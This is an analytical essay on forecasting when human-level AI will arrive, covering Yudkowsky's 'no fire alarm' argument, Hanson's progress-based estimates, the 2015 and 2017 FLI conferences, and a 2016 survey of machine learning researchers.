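Yudkowsky did not argue that AGI was probably close, though readers easily took the essay that way. He wrote that nobody could say how many more insights AGI needed, and that he was not claiming "we know that AGI is imminent". One LessWrong commenter nevertheless wrote that the essay had raised their probability of short timelines "from very low to plausible". Yudkowsky did put a good deal of probability on AGI arriving with little visible sign outside a secret project, but that claim is about how much warning there would be, not when AGI would arrive.

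Another commenter's example makes the difference clear. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls at the start, and also just before the roll that ends the game. Nothing warns you, and your estimate was never a mistake. Let each roll stand for a year. The chance of a 1 within the next twenty years is then

1 − (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and it stays at 64% for as long as the game lasts. With a 200-sided die there is just as little warning, but the chance within twenty years is only about 10%, close to Karnofsky's threshold. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come without an agreed warning, as the 1 does. He did not say how many sides the die had.

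Someone who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did could therefore accept his main point, as one critic in the comments did. She thought strong AI would need new theoretical ideas and disliked being told to feel urgency, but wrote that she guessed she did not disagree with "the 'no fire alarm' thing".

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" doesn't estimate how likely AGI is to arrive soon, so it can't show that safety work should start now. It supports the narrower claim that people who intend to start later should not count on a signal that it is time. Yudkowsky expected leading researchers to call AGI imminent only once they could see how to build it with their current tools, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once a machine seemed clever to them in ways they could not explain. He thought AGI would be almost finished or already built by then.

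He also knew from raising money for MIRI that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He advised students who meant to give later to donate about $5 every three months, changing the amount and the recipient each time, so that they kept making the decision. He advised people who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and to publish it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay and quoted his closing warning that those who wait will in the average case not act "until after it's essentially over".

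### MIRI's timelines and the bet with Caplan

Earlier that year, MIRI's senior staff had reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that shorter timelines to AGI now seemed "more likely than they were previously thinking". They cited growing excitement and funding, the leading laboratories that had made AGI their stated goal, clearer signs that such work could be profitable, and AlphaGo.

MIRI's researchers had reached no consensus, but on average they gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Together they still gave a "medium-to-high probability" to there being no AGI by 2035. MIRI published no figures, but this wording does not suggest that they thought AGI by 2035 was clearly more likely than not. The increase was enough to change their research plans, and they would keep some new work private to avoid speeding up AGI.

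In its fundraising post later that year, MIRI (2017) referred readers to both the strategy update and the fire alarm essay for its new views, which may have helped readers merge the two claims. The update also shows that MIRI's staff revised their timelines in response to gradual, disputable evidence, without any fire alarm.

Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan has also been treated as evidence of his timeline, but it concerns human extinction rather than the arrival of AGI. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date (Caplan 2017), so AGI could arrive long before 2030 without settling the bet.

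Caplan described it as mainly a bet on interest rates. Money that doubles in 13 years grows at

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

a year, and he did not expect to earn that much elsewhere after inflation. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. Someone who could borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5% would get better terms there, however likely they thought doom was. The terms therefore say very little about the probability that either man gave to extinction.

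Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning his. He was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world, and he warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask of this luck. That suggests he was worried about the 2020s, but it isn't a forecast.

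Nobody else took up the offer for nine years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 on the same terms. The deadline is still 2030, so Caplan's money will double in less than four years, a return of more than 19% a year. He still scorned the idea that AI would cause human extinction, but he admitted that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

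### Whether concern can build up without an alarm

Etzioni disagreed with Yudkowsky and argued that early signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine, would give people ample time. An EA Forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, replied that this fails if AGI follows soon after those signs appear. Etzioni's argument depends on an estimate of that gap, just as Yudkowsky's depends on an estimate of how many sides the die has.

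Grace (2021) had no firm view on whether AGI would have a fire alarm, but doubted that such alarms were important even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. She thought alarms sometimes work because they wake sleeping people, because an authority has ordered everyone out, or because the noise is unbearable. They can also give a nervous person a justification for leaving, but other evidence can do the same.

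She thought groups usually respond to danger by talking. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, a third goes to look, and the worry grows or fades. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She gave the example of recombinant DNA research, where a few worried scientists persuaded their field to take precautions, although others opposed them to the end. Concern about the ozone layer also began with small groups, before a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences led to national bans on the chemicals responsible.

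Grace was also unsure that the smoke experiment supported Yudkowsky's argument. The smoke was harmless, so the groups that stayed in the room were in a sense correct. Those who had not reported it said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who overheard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though the others could not see what they did. Fear of looking frightened does not easily explain that result. She suspected that people dislike standing out for any reason, but she still thought it likely that groups often do too little about risks.

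Her practical advice was therefore different. Someone whose best guess is that AGI does not yet call for action should not rush to act merely because no alarm will ever sound. They should ask whether their friends' attitudes have made them too relaxed, correct for that, and keep watching the evidence. People can also build alarms by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting someone with authority to agree on what will happen when AI crosses them.

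Grace's examples are evidence against the claim that people can't act without a clear signal. They are weaker evidence that people act in time, since she chose them from risks that did attract concern. Yudkowsky had also allowed that researchers might start to admit to shorter timelines near the end, so a gradual rise in concern would not by itself refute him. His assumption that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI now looks weaker. A later commenter pointed out that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI. If such an AI can exist for years before AGI, people have strong evidence for longer than the essay led them to expect.

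Three kinds of evidence would help decide between the two views. Repeated surveys, which Muehlhauser had suggested, could show whether researchers' predicted dates converge as AI improves, as Grace's account suggests, or stay just as scattered. Historians could collect expert forecasts for many technologies, including those that never arrived, and count how often the forecasts shortened from "decades" to "a few years" before the invention appeared. A commenter under the essay proposed asking researchers to name their own fire alarm, so that someone could follow up later. The follow-up would show whether most of them changed their plans when their chosen event happened or, as Yudkowsky's view implies, explained it away.

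None of this would show whether the response came early enough, because that depends on when AGI arrives. Grace was closer to Yudkowsky on this question than the rest of her argument suggests. She wrote in a footnote that people would probably coordinate to act on AI at some point, but that she suspected it would be too late.

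## Hanson's view: past progress points to a century or more

Yudkowsky thought nobody could say how far away AGI was, but Hanson thought people who had worked on AI for decades could make a fair guess if they were asked about their own work instead of about AGI.

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA, before he became an economist. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI, where the other talks made him think about how far the field had come in two decades. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in sentences, about 27% of which human judges rated true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he kept adding to until 2017, Hanson guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best.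 A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, and they had not noticed progress speeding up.

### Twenty years and five percent

If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years and keeps to that pace, the whole journey takes

20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years.

If the past 20 years covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years at the same rate, leaving 180 to 380. Hanson concluded more cautiously that there was probably "at least a century to go", and maybe a great many centuries.

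Over the next five years, he put the same question to experts he met at talks and workshops. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can redefine a field by the parts that succeeded. The table gives most of the answers, and its last column shows the results of the arithmetic above.

| Year | Expert and field | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left at a constant pace |
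|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 5% | steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, language processing | 20% | not given | 80 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | rising | over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early vision | 5% | falling | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | falling | 180 |
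| 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | rising | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | rising | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | rising | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

Two experts said that computers had already reached or passed human level at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable.

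The sample was small and informal. Muehlhauser described it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" in his study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The answers also matched Hanson's own view, and Grace (2015) wondered in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* whether he somehow inspired modesty or agreement in the people he talked to.

### If the pace rises or the distance is wrong

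The constant pace matters more to the result than the exact percentage does. Suppose instead that each twenty-year period covers twice as much ground as the one before. A field that starts with 5% then covers 10%, 20% and 40%, and has come 75% of the way after 80 years. If *s* is the share covered in the first twenty years, the whole journey takes

20 × log₂(1 + 1/*s*) years.

| Share covered in the first 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 20 years |
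|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 |
| 2.5% | 780 | 87 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 |

The table also shows how the forecast changes when an expert misjudges the remaining distance. If an expert reports 5% progress but the goal is twice as far away as they think, the true figure is 2.5%. That mistake adds 400 years at a constant pace, but only about 19 if the pace doubles every twenty years.

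Hanson's first respondents saw no acceleration, but the later ones often did. Kelley placed it in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the previous five, roughly when deep learning took off. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still counts only one expert who observed acceleration, although the table below it shows four. Probably nobody revised the summary as the list grew. Grace suggested that some experts might regard steady exponential growth as a constant pace, so even an answer of "no acceleration" is ambiguous.

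### Newcomers and veterans

AI Impacts later applied Hanson's method to a larger group. Its 2016 survey had asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the way to human level the subfield had advanced in that time. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates 107 of the answers at a constant pace and gets a median of 36 years from 2020. The same calculation gives 372 years for Hanson's respondents, which is what an answer of 5% progress in 20 years, given in 2012, implies (400 − 20 − 8).

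Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts split its sample by experience, the median was 24 years for researchers with less than ten years in their subfield, 86 for those with at least ten, and 142 for those with at least twenty. The last group had only eight people, but the trend supports his objection.

The veterans could still be wrong. Newcomers may give shorter estimates because they overrate recent progress, or because most of the progress happened recently. Suppose a field covered 2% of the distance in one decade and 8% in the next. A veteran would correctly report 10% in twenty years, and at that rate the rest would take 180 years. A colleague who arrived halfway through would correctly report 8 of the remaining 98 percentage points in ten years, which leaves about 112 years. The veteran's estimate is longer only because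 it includes the slow decade. In the survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

### Decades to one question, centuries to the other

When surveys asked AI researchers when human-level AI would arrive, they usually said in a few decades. Hanson thought the answers to his own question about past progress deserved more trust, and explained why in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He relied on construal-level theory, which describes how people think about near and distant things. People who consider something abstractly tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details, so they are confident of a happy marriage but unsure whether next week with their partner will go well. Researchers asked when human-level AI will arrive tend to think in this abstract way, whereas a researcher who has spent twenty years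 on one set of problems knows which of them are still unsolved.

Hanson also thought the surveys were inconsistent, because researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for machines being able to do nearly everything. Grace suggested that Hanson's question might also correct for people's optimism about their own projects, because answering it involves extrapolating from the past.

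But his question is only partly concrete. Experts can remember what their field achieved in twenty years, but to express that as a percentage they have to judge the whole distance to human level, which is as abstract as naming a date. Early researchers misjudged that distance when they expected a chess program to capture the core of human thought.

The larger survey also weakens the claim that the two questions produce different answers. When asked directly for an even chance of HLMI, its respondents gave a median of 40 years, which is 36 years from 2020 and matches the extrapolated figure. Much of the original gap between decades and centuries therefore seems to come from differences between the people asked. Hanson's list contains no dates from the people on it, so it is not evidence that their dates would have contradicted their progress estimates. The two samples also came from different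 fields, as the 2016 survey included only machine learning researchers and nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. Hanson's question is a useful check on a date given without much thought, but its answers deserve more trust than the dates only when the expert can say what is still missing and the pace has been steady.

### Booms, lumps and tools

Hanson also expected a long wait because of earlier bursts of excitement about AI and automation, which he listed in the 2019 interview as the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. Each time, people pointed to demonstrations of things machines had never done before, and he saw no sign that the current boom was different. Karnofsky had counted only one real false alarm, but he was counting periods when researchers expected human-level AI, rather than all periods of excitement. Hanson's count is a good reason not to treat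 an impressive demonstration as proof that AI is near. It is weaker evidence that any particular boom will fail, since a technology that eventually works may have had several disappointing booms first.

In December 2016 he applied this to deep learning in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He compared it to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes, which allows striking demonstrations but leaves out the small pipes, where most of the value lies. He had heard that most firms would gain more from simple statistics on carefully cleaned data. He argued that even if self-driving vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades, job automation would stay within its historical range. Ten more jobs of that size would have to disappear in the same period to put it clearly outside that range. He concluded that deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades. Karnofsky had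 just given transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving in that period.

AI could arrive early even if the average wait is long. Hanson considered the extreme case where AI arrives in a single leap after an average of two centuries. As with the 200-sided die, this gives about a 10% chance within twenty years. Hanson therefore also needed to argue that progress is not what he called "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few big steps. If progress consists of many small steps and most of them remain, the chance of finishing in the next few years is much lower than in the single-leap case. As evidence, he noted that the most-cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was in line with seventy years of computer innovation.

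He expected small steps because he thought intelligence consists of many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks. He thought firms, nations and animals succeed mostly because of many small things, and he saw no reason for minds to be different. He compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its time on 100 of them. Someone who understood those 100 lines would understand most of what the program was doing at any moment, but still could not build it. He therefore doubted that computing power alone would be enough, and used cockroaches to make the point that Muehlhauser had made with honeybees.

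The human species is a counterexample, since it pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time. Hanson replied that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same structure, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking let people accumulate culture. That explains the leap without a new brain design, but it also means that modest improvements can have enormous effects once they pass a threshold, and AI might have similar thresholds. He said he would change his mind if someone showed him single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He suggested an experiment in which researchers separately vary a system's architecture and the effort they put into it. If a better architecture improved performance by 10%, his view would stand, but an improvement by a factor of 100 would make a sudden breakthrough plausible.

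### Brain emulations might come first

Hanson's estimate of centuries applies to AI that people design. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* explores a world in which brain emulations, or "ems", arrive earlier. Engineers making an emulation would copy a living person's complete set of mental tools instead of inventing each one.

Emulations could also bring human-level AI sooner. Hanson reasoned that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of ordinary progress amount to 20 doublings. If ems arrived after 150 years, ten doublings would remain. An em economy might double every month and so complete them in ten months. On these assumptions, ordinary AI would reach human level in about 150 years instead of 300. Ems would themselves be machines with human abilities, so his long estimate for ordinary AI does not imply that people will be the only intelligent workers for centuries.

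### More hardware, more people, fewer methods

The example of the ems shows that Hanson ties progress to economic growth rather than to the passing of years. This matters for the most serious objection to his arithmetic, that the resources going into AI were growing very fast. At the rate Bostrom used, computers become about a thousand times more powerful in twenty years. If a thousandfold increase brought a field 5% of the way, the other 95% would need 19 more such increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷. Bostrom's estimate for simulating the evolution of nervous systems called for at most about 10²⁸ times the power of the best computer of 2013. Engineers seem unlikely to need vastly more computation than blind evolution did, so either progress would speed up well before computers improved that much, or hardware was never the main constraint. An answer of 10% implies a factor of 10²⁷, just inside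 Bostrom's range.

Hanson can reply that software is the constraint. But the number of researchers and their funding were also growing, and he would have to explain why more people would not find the missing tools faster. Growth cannot continue forever, though, and if the past pace depended on it, progress will slow when it ends. The constant-pace estimate may then be too short.

AI Impacts' calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AI needs every subfield to reach that level, the slowest sets the date, and Husfeldt's answer gives about 4,000 years. Another objection is that a single learning method could serve many subfields at once, in which case their separate histories would be a poor guide to future progress. Hanson recognised that people who thought current machine learning needed only more data and computing power would expect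 AI much sooner, but he thought it still failed at too many known problems. Karnofsky had discussed the same disagreement with his advisers, over whether AI needs few or many insights.

Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts alongside Robert Long, thought Hanson's long timeline explained much of his disagreement with the AI risk community about how much attention AI deserved.

### What Hanson has said since 2023

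Hanson restated his position on AI risk in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as writing that if past trends continued, the world economy would probably enter a roughly decade-long transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which it might double every few months or faster.

In July 2024 Hanson debated the subject with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis*, Shapira (2024) summarised Hanson as believing that AGI could take a hundred years. Hanson said the measure he cared about most was the share of jobs that machines could do more cheaply than people. When Shapira asked whether people might still be better than AI at some jobs in 2100, he answered, "That's not at all crazy." His answer is weaker than a forecast, because someone could agree with it while expecting machines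 to do nearly all jobs by 2060.

Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of task AI could handle and how well. He pointed to language models that answered questions on any subject and to self-driving cars that coped with more and more unusual situations, though they had not yet replaced many drivers. Hanson wanted a theory of why such abilities should matter before he would track them. People can check his own measure, the share of jobs automated, against decades of employment data, but it can rise late. In 2016 he had listed reasons why firms are slow to profit from better predictions, including a shortage of skilled staff and the need to reorganise. The same obstacles could keep the share of automated jobs low for years after machines could do the work.

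## What participants said at the 2015 and 2017 conferences

Many of the people in this debate met at two Future of Life Institute (FLI) conferences, the first in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and the second at Asilomar in January 2017. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Grace attended both, Hanson attended the first, and Karnofsky attended the second. At both, AI researchers from universities and companies discussed human-level AI with people who already worried about it. Later accounts of what they said about when it might arrive contradict each other, and in at least one, two questions are mixed up.

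### Puerto Rico, January 2015

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes the first conference as part of a campaign to make AI safety research mainstream. Before 2015, many AI researchers dismissed talk of risk as scaremongering, and some who were worried kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. To attract them, the organisers chose a beach resort, charged nothing because Tallinn was paying, kept reporters out and picked the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". With Russell's help, they also recruited a committee of leading researchers, including the three founders of DeepMind.

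Roughly 70 researchers attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute promised in the programme that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without their permission (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The institute called this "Chatham House Rules", but the usual rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify the speaker.

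Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke in a session on whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. A separate session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered what would happen after that, with Bostrom and Musk as speakers and Yudkowsky as a panellist. Hanson was on neither panel and discussed the economy instead. The programme links to slides from many of the talks but to nothing from the panel discussions.

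The conference produced an open letter that more than 8,000 people eventually signed. It called for AI research to aim at beneficial intelligence rather than intelligence of any kind, and referred to a list of research topics. During the meeting, Musk also pledged $10 million for safety research, which went to FLI to pass on to researchers. MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year at the time, according to Open Philanthropy's report of that August.

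Participants could support both without agreeing on a date. Tegmark compares safety research to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, even if they don't expect one. He reports the argument that research should start now unless we are 100% sure that superhuman AI won't arrive this century. Almost anyone can accept that, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks might not have. In December 2014 he told Tegmark he was 100% sure it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime, and he insisted on that figure when Tegmark asked whether he meant 99%. The argument requires a much lower probability than Karnofsky's ten percent, and Tegmark used the insurance comparison only to justify a "modest investment".

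### One poll with two medians

FLI also polled the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark lists the poll among surveys that asked how many years it would take for human-level AGI to become at least 50% likely. He gives a median answer of 2055 and adds that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. FLI's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the poll in nearly the same words but gives a median of 2045.

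One of the two years is probably a slip, but neither source explains the difference. The web page's reading list includes *Life 3.0* and Yudkowsky's essay of October 2017, so someone edited the page after the book came out without changing 2045. That could mean 2045 is correct, or that nobody compared the two years.

In seven other surveys, the median year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The researchers at Puerto Rico were typical if the correct figure is 2045, but if it is 2055, they expected AI a little later than most groups, which would be surprising at a conference about preparing for it.

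Neither source gives the full wording of the question, the number of answers or the quartiles. The group photograph shows about 80 people, including economists, lawyers and philosophers, so probably no more than a few dozen AI researchers answered. The definition may also have been stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only most professions. Tegmark uses "human-level AGI" for a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as people.

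For a sense of how precise such a poll can be, the best comparison is the 2011 conference poll mentioned earlier, which FHI ran. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) gives its wording and quartiles. Around the median of 2050 for an even chance, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080. In a bell-shaped distribution, a 40-year range for the middle half implies a standard deviation of about 30 years (40 ÷ 1.35). With 30 dated answers, the standard error of the median is then roughly

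1.25 × (40 ÷ 1.35) ÷ √30 ≈ 7 years.

The real answers were lopsided, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that another 30 people from the same population could easily have given a median of 2043 or 2057.

The calculation also assumes a random sample, but the participants were invited guests. People who think human-level AI is centuries away have less reason to attend a conference about its future, which probably made the median too early. Tegmark does not describe how FLI collected the answers. If people raised their hands or discussed the question first, some may have moved towards what their colleagues seemed to think, making the answers more alike than their private opinions.

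Tegmark uses the poll only to argue that leading experts disagree and so nobody knows the date. The poll is good enough evidence for that, because both versions report answers ranging from decades to centuries, and pressure to conform would have hidden disagreement rather than created it.

### Asilomar, January 2017

The second meeting was about twice as large. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names more than 150 people. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* includes guests from outside AI research, such as a United Nations adviser and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors. The confidentiality rule was now a "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the institute posted recordings and slides only if the speaker approved. Conn expected it to be able to post almost everything.

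A two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants came first. One of its panels was on the question "Will we ever build human-level AI?" and another was called "Prediction". Tallinn moderated the prediction panel, which had three members. Allan Dafoe studied the global politics of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, had co-founded both FLI and the forecasting site Metaculus. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, had an FLI grant to identify which uncertainties about AI matter for decisions. Conn doesn't link to a recording of the discussion.

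At the main conference, the organisers again treated the date of human-level AI separately from its consequences. On the Saturday morning, Hassabis, Kurzweil and Yann LeCun of Facebook gave talks on whether, when and how it would arrive, and a panel that included Etzioni and Bengio then discussed the same questions. This may have been the panel that Yudkowsky challenged to name something AI could not do within two years. He attended the conference, and the deadline he later gave for one panellist's prediction fits a panel held in January 2017, but he does not name the event in his essay. If so, most of the morning panel thought AGI was very far off. A few hours later, another panel agreed that superintelligence was possible.

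### The superintelligence panel

That second panel had nine members: Musk, Russell, Kurzweil, Hassabis, Bostrom, Tallinn, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Tegmark moderated and asked them several short questions. The answers to the first two questions below come from the Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think About Better-Than-Human Artificial Intelligence*.

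| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible? | All nine thought so. |
| Will it actually happen? | Seven said yes, though Harris added that a catastrophe could prevent it. Bostrom said "probably". Musk gave a joke answer. |
| How long after human-level AI? | Answers ranged from days to years, and accounts differ on how many people gave each. |

The Marketing AI Institute reports that the panellists were split on the third question, with several expecting a gap of some years and others a gap of days. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* reports a consensus on years, apart from Musk, who was playing to the crowd. Neither source lists the other panellists' answers by name.

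Musk said that once AI was as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it might be only days before it was smarter than all of humanity put together. He was therefore counting from a later point than the one in the question, since a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person may be far from matching the most inventive one.

An answer of "years" is hard to interpret because it could mean two years or twenty-nine. The most-cited researchers in the Müller and Bostrom survey gave a 5% chance that machines would far surpass people within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty. A panellist who said "years" might have agreed with those researchers, but one who said "days" expected something the researchers thought very unlikely.

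Selman questioned whether the gap could be measured at all. He expected AI to pass human ability in some areas before others, in "an uneven process", so there may be no single moment from which to count. Big Think quotes Kurzweil from the recording as saying that people dismiss each advance as not really AI. He expected them to do the same with AGI, which would have existed for a few years by the time they stopped arguing about it. If he is right, half the gap could pass before most people agreed that it had begun.

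Hassabis suggested that leading developers might agree to spend, for example, three years verifying their systems. They could do this after reaching human-level AI if superintelligence were still ten years away, but if it would follow within days, they would have to do it beforehand, on systems less capable than the ones they are worried about. Bostrom thought a slow transition would be better but hard to achieve, because whoever reaches superintelligence first gains so much. He hoped the leader would be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months, according to longer quotations in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*.

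The panel's agreement on the first two questions is weak evidence about timing, because even Hanson, who expected human-designed AI to take centuries, could also have said that superintelligence was possible. Harris warned that people who take comfort in the idea that AI is 50 or 100 years away are assuming they know how long it takes to build it safely.

The choice of panellists also made agreement more likely. Bostrom and Tallinn had given talks in the same session, and Musk and Tallinn were helping to pay for the conference. Some well-known doubters attended but were on other panels. Etzioni had been on one that morning, and Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu had discussed jobs the day before. Tegmark uses Ng to illustrate the view that superhuman AGI is hundreds of years away.

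### Whether the estimates shortened

Some accounts of Asilomar make it look as if expectations had changed dramatically since Puerto Rico. The Trustless Computing Association wrote that all the panellists agreed superintelligence might be "just years or a decade away". A decade from January 2017 is 2027, whereas the two medians from 2015 were 2045 and 2055. Big Think also presents "days to years" as a range of predictions for when superintelligence will arrive.

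Both seem to have mistaken answers about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence for answers about when superintelligence would arrive. A panellist who expected human-level AI in 2055 and superintelligence in 2058 would have been correct to answer "years" to Tegmark's question. The panel's answers therefore can't show that anyone's estimate had shortened.

A fair test would compare similar people's answers to the same question at each meeting. This is difficult partly because the result of the first poll is uncertain. Tegmark's book puts the median at 2055 and FLI's website puts it at 2045, so a 2017 median of 2050 would be earlier than one and later than the other. The guests also changed. Nearly 50 of the people in the 2015 photograph are among the names for 2017, but they made up only about three in ten of the 2017 group, and LeCun, Ng and Etzioni were all new. The choice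 of guests could have moved the median in either direction even if nobody had changed their mind.

A fall between the two polls could also be due to chance. If each poll had a standard error of 7 years, the difference between two independent polls would have a standard error of about 10 years (7 × √2). Chance could then easily explain a fall of eight or ten years, and only a fall of about 20 years would be hard to attribute to it. The overlap between the two groups would reduce this error somewhat. The best evidence would come from comparing the two answers of each person who attended both conferences.

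Some participants probably came to expect AI sooner during these years. MIRI's staff reported such a change in 2017, and several of them attended both conferences. But they gave their own reasons for it, and their report does not show that the other participants had changed their expectations too.

### How disagreement became a principle

Participants at Asilomar extended the 2015 open letter into 23 principles for AI research and its use. Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Russell and Kurzweil were among the signatories. Principle 19, "Capability Caution", states that because there was no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Principle 20, "Importance", states that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with matching care and resources.

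The first of these applies to timelines, although it does not mention dates. Anyone who plans on no AGI before 2100 is assuming an upper limit on AI's capabilities until then. Brooks's "100%" would violate the principle, but Hanson's view does not necessarily do so, because he expected a long wait without ruling out an early arrival.

The principle is one-sided. In his book, Tegmark treats it as a myth that we know superhuman AI will come this century, and equally a myth that we know it won't. A principle that reflected both points would also have included a warning against assuming that AI will soon be able to do everything. The one-sided version makes sense, as insurance does, if being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

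Ng disputed that comparison. He told Tegmark that concern about the risks might do harm by taking up people's attention and holding back AI research. Someone who agrees with him could accept that nobody knows the limits of future AI and still want to spend very little on preparing for it. The principles specify only that resources should be in proportion to what is at stake, not an amount, so people who disagreed about how likely AGI was this century could sign the same text while favoring very different budgets.

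## Whether researchers' estimates are evidence

People who wanted a date for human-level AI usually took one from a survey of AI researchers. Supporters of these surveys thought that the people who build AI should know more than others about how fast it is improving. Anyone could also read the results, whereas almost nobody could check the private conversations behind Karnofsky's ten percent estimate. Critics suspected that most researchers had no estimate until somebody asked for one. Both sides could cite results from a 2016 survey.

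### The survey of 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) answered. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views.

In this survey, HLMI meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

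Grace and colleagues calculated these figures in three steps:

1. Each respondent supplied three points. Some gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. For each respondent, they found the gamma curve that came closest to the three points. A gamma curve rises smoothly from zero towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape.
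3. For every future year, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves.

An average can be far from what most people said. If nine researchers in ten see no chance of HLMI within nine years and the tenth is sure of it, the average is 10%. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer for the chance of HLMI within ten years was 1%, and the median answer for when the chance would reach 10% was 15 years. The split was less extreme than in the example, but most respondents still thought HLMI within nine years was less than 10% likely, and a minority who thought it more likely raised the average.

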